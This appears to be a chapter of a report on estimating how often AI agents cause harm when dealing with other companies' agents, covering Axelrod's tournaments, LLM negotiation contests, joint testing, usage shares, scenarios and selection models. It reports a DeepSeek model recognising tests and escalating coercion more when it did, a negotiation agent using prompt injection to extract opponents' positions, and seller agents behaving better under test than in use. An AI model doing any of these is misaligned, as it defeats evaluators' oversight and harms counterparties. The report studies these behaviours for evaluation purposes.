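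An agent may also recognise that a script is artificial and change its behaviour. The forum post *coercion and deception in ai to ai management* reports that a DeepSeek model's visible reasoning showed awareness of a test in 10 of 30 conversations with another AI. Presenting the model's role as a coordinator among peers, rather than a manager, reduced this to 4 of 30. The model tended to escalate further in conversations where it recognised the test, so test awareness does not always make an agent look safer.

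If the agent recognises the test in a third of runs and the measured harm rate is 10%, the rate in the other runs could be anywhere from zero, if all the harm occurs in the runs with recognition, to 15%, if none does. A tester can narrow this range by reading the agent's reasoning, but an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Another check is to replace some scripted messages with real ones. Check Point did this in a follow-up and found that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as its scripted ones. This suggests that the scripted wording did not cause the effect, though Laurmaa gives no figures for the comparison.

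Checks of this kind cannot show how often a behaviour will occur, because the tester decides how often each script runs. To get more varied suggestions, PopGen prompts the language model to attach a probability to each behaviour it proposes. If a company used these probabilities as weights, they would reflect the model's estimate of how plausible each kind of seller is, and the company would still have to compare them with real encounters before relying on them.

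## Agents built by other people: tournaments, joint tests and records of use

A script contains only behaviour that the tester has thought of. Agents built by other people can surprise the tester, but those people then decide which types of agent are in the panel.

### Axelrod's first tournament

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes two tournaments in which programs written by other people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. On each move, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores more on any single move, but over 200 moves two players who always defect score 200 points each, while two who always cooperate score 600.

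Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, most of them submitted by people who had published on game theory. Each played every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which chose its moves at random. A program's result was its average score over these 15 partners, so each partner had a weight of 1/15.

The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that are never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. Nice programs earned about 600 points with one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the rest. Downing's program initially assumed that its partner would not respond to its choices, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit for Tat's replies brought it back to cooperation, and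 Tit for Tat scored 597 against it, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every program against every other, so readers can work out which program would have won if the set of entrants had been slightly different.

| Change to the field | Winner | Winner's average | Tit for Tat's average |
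|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 504.5 |
| Graaskamp's program stays out | Tideman and Chieruzzi's program | 514.1 | 497.9 |
| Downing's program stays out | The program that came third | 509.3 | 497.9 |
| A second RANDOM enters | Tideman and Chieruzzi's program | 505.0 | 500.6 |

Tit for Tat loses first place under any one of these changes, although its average falls by less than seven points. A tournament can therefore give a fairly steady estimate of one agent's performance and still be a poor guide to which of two close rivals is better.

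That steadiness depends on the mix of partners staying roughly the same. Tit for Tat averaged 599 points against the eight nice programs and 397 against the other seven. If only a fifth of its partners had been nice, its average would have been 437.

The field also lacked some strong strategies that entrants could easily have used. Axelrod had sent prospective contestants a sample program that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. It would have won with 532 points, but nobody submitted it. In a market, owners can see what earns money and switch to it, so such a strategy might not stay unused for long.

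Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and having the group winners play a final. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. This is weaker evidence against Tit for Tat than it looks, because most finalists were nice and the nice programs' averages against one another differ by only about a point in 600.

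### The second field and Axelrod's reweighting

Axelrod published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. It drew 62 programs from six countries, most of them written by computer hobbyists, and Tit for Tat won again. The entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with it. The second set of entries was thus partly a response to the first result, much as sellers may respond to the release of a purchasing agent.

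Axelrod then asked whether Tit for Tat would have won with a different mix of entrants. He found that a formula using only a program's scores against five particular programs accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall averages. He treated each of the five as representing a constituency, and the variation the formula left unexplained as a sixth constituency. He then recalculated the results six times, each time making a different constituency five times as large.

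Tit for Tat came first in five of the six recalculations and second in the other. When Axelrod enlarged a representative's constituency, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.90 to 0.96, and when he enlarged the unexplained part, the correlation was 0.82. In the recalculation that Tit for Tat lost, which had more partners like a program called Revised State Transition, the winner would have been an entry that had originally finished 49th. That entry cooperates early on and then tests how much it can get away with, and Revised State Transition was easy to exploit.

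A tester can do the same with harm rates by finding a few counterparts that predict the overall rate and increasing the weight of each in turn. This would show how much the estimate depends on each behaviour's share of the panel. It would not cover behaviour that no entrant submitted.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) filled in some of that missing behaviour in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovering the original programs and running the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%, so chance could easily have produced a different winner from the same entrants.

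Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern library of 209. When they added between one and four, which made up at most 6% of the field, Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. When they added all 209, which made up 77% of the field, the best of the original strategies, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and Tit for Tat ranked lower. Researchers had produced 11 of the top 16 strategies by automated training. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and Tit for Tat never won.

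Tit for Tat's victory, which Axelrod called "very robust indeed", held when the shares of his own entrants changed. The later tournaments show that it does not hold once most of the partners are new, which is the situation a tester faces before an agent ecosystem exists.

### Competitions with language-model agents

Recent competitions have used the same idea with agents that negotiate in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, so the teams could compete only on the software around it.

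The agents took part in text scenarios such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. As in Melting Pot, an agent's copies were sometimes the majority and sometimes a minority. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 others they had kept back, then had the leading entries play one another.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result in a scenario. Only five did clearly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, possibly because they had fitted their agents to partners they knew.

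Outside entrants built the focal agents in this contest, but the organisers wrote the counterparts for most of the evaluation, drawing on patterns such as naive altruism and stubbornness. The entrants' agents met one another only in the last round, so most of the contest has the limits of a test with scripted partners.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which each agent's counterparts were the other entrants' agents. The organisers recruited 253 participants from more than 50 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. Each participant wrote a prompt for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent then negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

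Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often, but when they did, they won less for themselves than colder agents did. Dominant agents won more when they reached agreement. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them with a standard bargaining question. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on its opponents' ratings of the experience. The agent that won the overall prize prepared at length before negotiating and had safeguards to keep its plans from the other side.

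To decide how many negotiations to run, Vaccaro and colleagues repeatedly simulated the contest from preliminary results. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same agent to win in 95% of simulations. This accounts for chance variation among a fixed set of entrants, but it doesn't show who would win among 253 other people's agents. The table of Axelrod's first tournament suggests that a single entry could change the winner.

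### Prize-seekers and commercial deployers

Contest entrants try to score well under the contest's rules. Vaccaro and colleagues rewarded agents for leaving a good impression as well as for winning value, and the Concordia organisers told participants to look for chances to cooperate. A company that sells servers might not care about making a good impression or cooperating, but it would have other reasons for restraint, such as repeat customers, legal liability and the marketplace's rules. Contest entrants risk little more than a lower score if they use a dirty trick, so it is unclear whether their agents would do more or less harm than commercial ones.

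Entrants may not design their programs to do well under the scoring rule. Axelrod ranked programs by total points, but Rapoport and colleagues conclude from the programs' descriptions that most were built to beat each opponent. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, and it would have come last if the ranking had counted matches won.

Both recent contests also gave every entrant the same model. This made them fairer and cheaper, but it removed one of the main ways commercial agents differ. Counterparts built on a stronger model might resist hidden instructions that work on GPT-4o-mini, or write more effective ones.

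The two groups overlap somewhat. The entrant whose agent hid instructions reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems. One entrant is slight evidence of that, but a tactic's weight in a contest can differ greatly from its weight in a market. With 253 agents and equal weights, each opponent accounts for about 0.4% of another agent's encounters. If an opponent that hid instructions did harm in 80% of its encounters, as in the earlier example of a prompt-injecting seller, it would add only 0.3 percentage points to the harm rate. If sellers using the tactic made up a tenth of a real market, they would add eight percentage points.

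Organisers could partly correct for this by reporting results separately for entrants with different backgrounds. Vaccaro and colleagues asked participants about their experience in negotiation and AI, so the information exists. Suppose a focal agent's harm rate is 3% against hobbyists' agents and 9% against professionals', and 90% of entrants are hobbyists. The average harm rate in the contest is then 3.6%. If professionals will build 80% of the agents in the market, and they resemble the professionals in the contest, the better estimate is 7.8%. That resemblance is doubtful, because a company with a profitable secret tactic has good reason not to enter it in a public competition.

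Open competitions therefore seem more useful for discovering counterpart types than for estimating their shares. Vaccaro and colleagues found that negotiation theory, which comes from studies of people, did not explain why hidden instructions worked. A panel based on that theory alone could easily have omitted the tactic.

### Testing real agents together

A tester can avoid the difference between volunteers and deployers by testing with the deployers' own agents. Reid and colleagues recommend this where organisations share a set of rules, as in an online marketplace. The organisations' agreement would make joint tests compulsory. Each organisation would enter its agent in an isolated copy of the environment, and they would share the records and results.

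When the counterparts are unknown or no shared environment exists, Reid and colleagues advise a company to build a range of plausible counterparts and test against those. They rate this below joint testing because the result depends heavily on the company's assumptions about how other people build and configure their agents. They mention other instances of the company's own agent as one possible stand-in. These cost little and are readily available, but they are a poor choice on their own. In the contribution game described earlier, testing only with copies of Gemini would not have revealed the failures that a single Qwen agent caused.

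Reid and colleagues also argue that some failures, including tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining, arise only when the parties have genuinely different goals. A company that writes both sides of a negotiation has to invent the other side's goals, whereas in a joint test the seller's own staff supply them.

If the marketplace in the purchasing example requires its 200 registered sellers to take part, the buyer can run 100 trial negotiations with each seller's agent, or 20,000 in all. This gives a conditional harm rate for each agent, which the buyer can weight using the marketplace's log of past sales. The result is about the best evidence available before release, but it describes the market only on the day of the test and covers only one-to-one negotiations. If the purchasing agent will play three sellers off against one another, there are more than 1.3 million possible trios, so the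 buyer would have to sample them from the log.

Sellers also have a reason to enter a better-behaved version of their agent than the one they use. A seller that profits from delay could switch the delay off for the test. The marketplace can check by comparing the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in logged sales. If an agent replies within a minute in the test but takes two days in real sales, the buyer should not use its test result.

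Reid and colleagues report that several initiatives were building environments for such tests in August 2026, but they still list shared arenas among the open problems. An arena would have to run continuously, approximate real conditions over long periods and let independent organisations register their own agents. The negotiation competition had independent authors and a shared environment, but its agents were contest entries and each negotiation was separate from the others. Anthropic's marketplace for its employees involved real goods and owners, but Claude models acted for both sides.

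Reid and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to natural encounters. In the AI Village, run by the organisation Sage, agents built on leading models have worked in a shared environment with lasting memory for more than a year. When asked to interact with agents outside the village, they set up a public repository as a point of contact and listed themselves in registries that other agents use. The outside agents belong to other people, so the organisers don't choose how they behave. But the village's agents meet only those that use the same registries or respond to their approaches, and this group may have little in common with the sellers of server hardware.

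### Records of use as a sampling frame

Most companies cannot organise a joint test, so a tester may take the shares from existing records instead. Three plausible sources are an index of deployed agents, a table of how much people use each model, and a study of a platform where agents interact. Each measures something different, and none measures the focal agent's encounters.

An index has one entry per product. It can help a tester find types of agent that are missing from a panel, but weighting the entries equally would count a product with ten users as much as one with a million. An index can also hide similarities between agents listed under different company names. Reid and colleagues report that specialist suppliers now provide agents as a service, so dozens of sellers could be running the same design with the same fault.

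Usage tables usually measure requests, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or spending. Reid and colleagues found that internal work, such as coding and research, is one of the two main uses of agents in companies. This work adds to the totals, often without involving another company's agent. A model could lead such a table because programmers like it, yet rarely act for a seller. Suppose model A accounts for 60% of all tokens and model B for 40%, and dealings with other companies' agents use 1% of A's tokens and 10% of B's. If an encounter takes the same number of tokens on either model, B accounts for 87% of encounters.

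Studies of platforms come closer to describing a population of counterparts, because they can record who interacted with whom. But each study describes one platform with its own purpose. For instance, agents on the social network Moltbook post messages, and their behaviour there is weak evidence about how agents bargain over servers.

Registries of agents could eventually be a better sampling frame. Project NANDA at MIT is building one that several institutions will run together, with a record of each agent's accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of agents could inflate its members' scores or damage a rival's, because the scores will come from agents' reports about one another. A tester who chose a panel from the registry would also miss unregistered agents, and owners of hostile agents have the least reason to register them.

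### From usage shares to encounter shares

Even an accurate count of agents would not give the weights. Let aᵢ be type i's share of all agents, and let cᵢ be its *contact rate*, the average number of times a month that one agent of that type deals with the focal agent. The type's share of encounters is then

wᵢ = aᵢcᵢ / Σ aⱼcⱼ

where the sum covers all types. The two shares are equal only if every type has the same contact rate. The table applies the formula to an invented market of sellers' agents.

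| Type | Share of agents | Contacts per month | Share of encounters | Conditional harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops | 80% | 1 | 41% | 1% |
| Distributors | 19% | 4 | 39% | 2% |
| Exploiters | 1% | 40 | 20% | 40% |

Weighting by share of agents gives a harm rate of 1.6%. Weighting by share of encounters gives 9.3%, almost six times as much, because exploiters seek out the purchasing agent while small shops wait for it to contact them. Weighting by share of agents can also overstate harm. If the purchasing agent dealt only with approved sellers and exploiters could reach it just once every ten months (a contact rate of 0.1), the harm rate would be about 1.5%.

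Contact rates depend on both agents in a pair, so a tester cannot look them up in a general table. They vary with where the focal agent searches, which agents it replies to and whether other agents choose to approach it. A coding agent that starts its own worker agents deals mostly with copies of itself, regardless of its model's market share. An agent that always contacts the three cheapest sellers will meet aggressive discounters much more often than one that chooses sellers at random.

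The most direct way to learn each type's share of encounters is a limited release. If a company lets its agent make 1,000 purchases and records the counterpart each time, it can estimate these shares without knowing how many agents of each type exist. For a type with a 2% share, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points if the encounters were independent. But the purchases may involve only 20 sellers, which would make the estimate much less precise because one seller's choice of agent would affect dozens of purchases. The company also has to recognise each type from its behaviour, since counterparts may not reveal what they are. And a small release may not attract the exploiters that a large one would, so the pilot could underestimate their share.

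## Scenarios and selection models of the future mix

Usage records describe a market only up to the day someone compiles them. To estimate a later mix of agents, a tester can write several scenarios and compare them, or model how owners switch between agents and calculate where the shares would settle.

### Three scenarios for one agent

To build a scenario, the tester has to decide which counterpart types to include and in what shares, what instructions owners will give, which rules platforms will enforce, and whether counterparts will adapt to the focal agent. The table sets out these choices for the trading agent with four counterpart types, using the three invented mixes from the earlier example.

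| | Continuity with today | Closed platforms | Cheap open agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the focal agent | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Other commercial agents | 35% | 28% | 30% |
| Open-weight agents | 13% | 2% | 40% |
| Exploiters | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Instructions | Ordinary commercial goals | Fair dealing as a condition of entry | Mostly to earn as much as possible |
| Platform rules | Different on each site | Registration, with offenders expelled | Little enforcement |
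| Adaptation | Slow, with new model releases | Slow, because operators approve updates | Fast, as owners copy tactics that work |
| Harm rate | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.4% |

The three harm rates use the same four conditional rates, so they differ only because the shares differ. Platform rules and adaptation could matter as much. If closed platforms made every agent confirm its authority before a deal, and this halved each conditional rate, the harm rate there would fall to 1.0%. If exploiters in the open market refined their tactics and did harm in 60% of encounters instead of 40%, the rate there would rise to 11.4%. A tester can measure the effect of a platform rule by rerunning the panel under it, but can only guess how much exploiters will improve.

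### From scenarios to a release decision

A company could ask experts how probable each scenario is and use their answers to calculate a weighted average of the harm rates. Probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, in the table's order, give an average of 4.9%. Experts who are more worried about open agents might choose 20%, 20% and 60%, which gives 6.8%. If the release limit is 5%, as in the earlier example, the two sets of probabilities lead to opposite decisions.

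The company can also calculate the probability at which its decision would change. If it considers continuity twice as likely as closed platforms, the average exceeds 5% when the probability of the open scenario is above about 27%. Experts may find it easier to agree on whether the probability is above or below 27% than on an exact figure.

Weighting the scenarios equally requires no experts and gives an average harm rate of 5.1%, but the result depends on how the author divides the future into scenarios. Splitting the open scenario into two versions with the same harm rate, perhaps one for each of two popular open-weight models, raises the average to 6.2%. This is the duplicate problem applied to scenarios instead of counterparts.

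The company could instead report the range, 2.0% to 9.4%, without weights. This would reflect what it knows more honestly, but the 5% limit lies inside the range, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision. The harm rate could also exceed 9.4%. It would be 12.4% in a harsher scenario with 20% copies, 30% other commercial agents, 30% open-weight agents and 20% exploiters.

*Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, lets the company decide without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. An option's regret in a scenario is how much less it earns than the best option for that scenario. The company chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. In the next table, each deal brings in $10 and each harm costs $150. Having staff approve every deal costs $4 per deal and prevents half the harm.

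| Option | Continuity | Closed platforms | Open agents | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $4.00 | $7.00 | −$4.10 | $4.10 |
| Release with staff approval | $3.00 | $4.50 | −$1.05 | $2.50 |
| Wait | $0 | $0 | $0 | $7.00 |

A company using minimax regret would choose staff approval. A company that looked only at the worst outcome would wait, because waiting never loses money. With probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, plain release has the highest expected earnings, at $2.73 per deal compared with $2.36 for staff approval.

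The weakness of minimax regret is that one extreme scenario can determine the choice, however improbable it is. If the author had given the open scenario a harm rate of 8% instead of 9.4%, the largest regret for plain release would fall to $2.00, and the company would release without approval. The choice also depends on which options are listed, since each option's regret is measured against the best option in the same scenario.

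### Whether to put probabilities on scenarios

Climate researchers argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios without them in 2000. Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that users would then assign their own probabilities, likely knowing less than the scenarios' writers. Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that future emissions depend on human choices, so their probabilities are unlike those in the natural sciences. They worried that probabilities based on expert opinion would give a false impression of certainty.

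Both arguments apply to counterpart agents. A company that publishes three scenarios without weights leaves its customers to guess which is most likely. But the mix depends on decisions that marketplaces and regulators have not yet made, and a forecast of many exploiters could prompt marketplaces to tighten their rules.

The record of expert judgement is a reason for caution. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that 284 experts, as a group, made less accurate forecasts than simple statistical rules that extrapolated past trends. When he had experts work through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes often added up to more than one.

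Detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The combined event cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, but its average estimate was more than three times as high. A detailed scenario in which exploiters overrun a market could mislead a panel of experts in the same way.

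Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared two ways of combining expert judgments, weighting experts equally and weighting them by how well they answered test questions with known answers. The performance-based weights did better in 26 of 33 studies on a score that combined accuracy and precision, although equal weights were better on accuracy alone. The studies mostly concerned technical risks, where suitable test questions exist. A company could look for similar questions about agents, such as what share of a marketplace's deals next quarter will involve open-weight models.

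Using probabilities therefore seems reasonable, provided the company also reports the harm rate for each scenario and the 27% threshold. The company should set some probability aside for futures that nobody has described. If it reserves 10% and splits the rest 50/25/25, the overall harm rate lies between 4.5% and 8.4%, assuming that the harm rate in any undescribed future is between 1% and 40%.

### Calculating shares from payoffs

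Scenario writers set shares by judgement, whereas *empirical game theory* starts from measurements. Researchers run existing agents against one another, record what each earns and treat each agent as a strategy in a game. If they also assume that users switch to agents that earn more, they can calculate each agent's long-run share.

Huynh and colleagues did this for five models in the contribution game described earlier. Each agent starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the six agents contribute less than 120 units in total, there is a fixed chance, the *risk*, that they all lose whatever they kept. An equal share of the target is 20 units each. Unless the loss is certain, an agent that contributes less than another in its group can expect to end up with more, because both face the same risk.

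They seated every pair of models together in every split of the six places, with ten games per split at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. From the results they calculated f, the average payoff of an agent on each model in a population of N agents that form random groups of six. In the selection model, an agent picked at random compares itself with another and copies its model with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own)))

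where β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, as in the main analysis, an agent copies one that earns one unit more about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

The next step is the chance that a single newcomer on model A eventually takes over a population that runs model B:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ Πᵢ e^(−β(f_A(i) − f_B(i))))

The sum runs over j from 1 to N − 1, the product runs over i from 1 to j, and f_A(i) is the payoff to A when i agents use it. If the two models always have equal payoffs, every product equals 1 and ρ = 1/N, the value expected from chance alone.

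Finally, Huynh and colleagues assume that newcomers are rare enough that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population then switches from one model to another, and a model's long-run share is the fraction of time that everyone uses it.

| Population | Risk | Leading model | Its long-run share | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents | 10% | Qwen | 89% | 9% |
| 6 agents | 50% | Qwen | 66% | 28% |
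| 6 agents | 90% | Qwen | 47% | 47% |
| 30 agents | 10% | Qwen | 100% | 0% |
| 30 agents | 50% | Gemini | 100% | 100% |
| 30 agents | 90% | Gemini | 100% | 100% |

The last column averages each model's success rate in groups containing only its own copies, weighted by long-run share, so it does not describe mixed groups. If users chose among the five models at random, the same calculation would give 76% at 90% risk. Copying the better-paid agents therefore lowers the success rate to 47% in a population of six.

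Qwen does well in the small population because it contributes less than the agents around it. At 90% risk, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents often makes the group miss its target. The Qwen agent then expects 9.52 units and each Gemini agent 9.16, although six Gemini agents would have had 20 each. In a population of six, everyone is in that one group, so Qwen looks like the better choice. Its chance of taking over is 26%, above the 17% expected by chance.

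In a population of 30, the single Qwen agent still has an expected return of 9.52 units. But most groups don't contain it, and the average Gemini agent's expected return is about 18.1. Other agents therefore almost never copy Qwen, and its chance of taking over is close to zero. Gemini leads once the population reaches seven agents at 90% risk or eight at 50%.

A tester can turn these shares into a failure rate for a given focal agent. For example, a Gemini agent might join five partners that all run whichever model prevails at 90% risk. In the measured games, pooled over the three risks, such a group failed every time with five Qwen partners, 10% of the time with five GPT-5.6 Luna partners, and never with five Gemini partners. The long-run shares in the population of six are 47% for Qwen, 29% for Luna and 23% for Gemini, so the failure rate is about 50%. The shares from the population of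 30 give a rate of zero in the measured games, and equal weights on the five models would give 22%.

### Sensitivity of the predicted winner

Across resamples of the games, the leading model stayed the same at least 93% of the time. The assumptions about selection are less certain, since nobody knows what β would be for companies choosing agents. With β = 0.1 and six agents, no model's share exceeds 34%, and Luna narrowly replaces Qwen as the leader at 50% and 90% risk. With 30 agents, the leaders stay the same under weak selection, but Gemini's share at 50% risk falls from 100% to 66%.

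The winner also depends on which models are available. Removing a losing model never changed the winner, but removing the winner could change the outcome substantially. Without Gemini, Luna takes over the population of 30 at 50% and 90% risk, and groups of Luna agents meet the target only 75% and 80% of the time. A regulator could cause such a change by banning a model, as could a vendor by withdrawing one.

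The wording of the prompt could also affect which model wins. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that suggest an equal split, Qwen's average contribution in groups of its own copies rose from about 18 units to 35. They did not repeat the selection analysis with the new prompt, but an agent that contributes more than its partners loses the advantage that made Qwen win.

### Groups, instructions and what the market pays for

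A selection model can also predict which instructions owners will give. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with one of three language models and either selfish or collective instructions. The models wrote their strategies in words, then turned them into code, so hundreds of agents could play without querying a model at every move. Users compared results with a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's model and type of instruction. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations in three games: a public good, a collective risk and a shared resource.

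When groups had 64 agents, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions, depending on the game. Total earnings were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. When groups had four agents, 44% to 82% of users ended up with selfish instructions, and total earnings were 57% to 91% of the way from worst to best. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of agents with collective instructions. Such groups can earn much more than others, which gives users a reason to copy them.

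This fits the result for Gemini and Qwen. Copying the agent with the highest payoff spreads harmful behaviour when the harm falls on everyone being compared. It does so less when the harm falls on the offender's own group and others can see better results elsewhere. Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026) studied this difference directly in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. The network connecting the agents also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, prompts for 50 GPT-4o agents evolved over 100 generations, and cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on that network.

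A tester who writes a scenario should say whether owners compare individual agents or whole marketplaces. If sellers copy whichever agent had the best month, exploiters may spread. If buyers leave a marketplace where many deals go wrong, sellers there have a reason to keep exploiters out.

Instructions can also change in ways that the market does not reward. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. The agents answered arithmetic questions without knowing how the market paid. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

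Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in the market that fined agents for wrong answers. In the market that charged agents for each token they wrote, they wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The second market did not reward wrong answers, but shorter reasoning led to more of them. A harm rate could rise in the same way if a market rewarded quick deals and ended up with agents that skip checks on authority.

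Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which agents disappeared at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance, but it could also mean that rewriting a prompt tends to improve it. They point out that an earlier study, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, lacked this control. That study modelled many generations of agent deployment, but its design could not separate the effect of selection from a bias in how models rewrite strategies.

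Selection can also make counterparts more alike. In eight of the ten runs where agents paid per token, every final prompt descended from a single founding agent. A marketplace with many sellers could similarly have only one kind of agent, and the sellers might then all fail in the same situation.

### Adoption for reasons other than payoffs

Companies don't choose agents only by copying the highest earner. Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" and note that it leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to payoff. An agent that earns $1.00 more per deal but costs $1.50 more to run is also a worse choice, but the payoffs measured in a game would not include the running cost. Some companies will use whatever agent comes bundled with their purchasing software and never compare results.

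The order in which agents arrive could have a lasting effect on the mix. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to AI systems of their choice and came to prefer those that had answered correctly. Six systems competed for 100 steps, then a seventh joined for another 100. If market shares had been proportional to benchmark scores, the strongest system, Qwen3, would have received 29% of the questions. In the second 100 steps, it received 36% when it joined late and 58% when it had been there from the start.

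Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer struggles to gain its expected share of a market that one system already dominates, but their evidence is slight. DeepSeek V3.2 joined such a market late and received 12.0% of the questions, close to its benchmark-based share of 13.2%. It received 11.6% in the other simulation, where it had been present throughout. With only ten users, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The framework can include prices, capacity limits and restricted access, but this first experiment covered only users' preferences.

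New agents are a harder problem because they have no measured payoffs. Adding a sixth model to the design of Huynh and colleagues would take 750 more games with mixed groups, plus games among the new model's own copies, and the tester can run these only once the model exists. The design also mixes only two models per group, so it doesn't measure payoffs for groups that combine three or more.

A tester who already has a tactic in mind can use a scripted partner to stand in for a new agent. In the purchasing example, deals above the spending limit occur in 6% of negotiations with slow sellers and 0.2% with quick ones. If each such deal earns a seller an extra $2,000, delay brings in $116 more per negotiation. If an ordinary sale is worth $1,000 and delay drives away 5% of buyers, the seller loses $50 per negotiation, so other sellers have a reason to copy the tactic and the harm rate could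 approach 6%. If delay drives away 15% of buyers, the loss rises to $150 and the tactic will probably die out. The company can measure how often its own agent would walk away from a slow seller, but not how often other buyers would, and sellers will take both into account.
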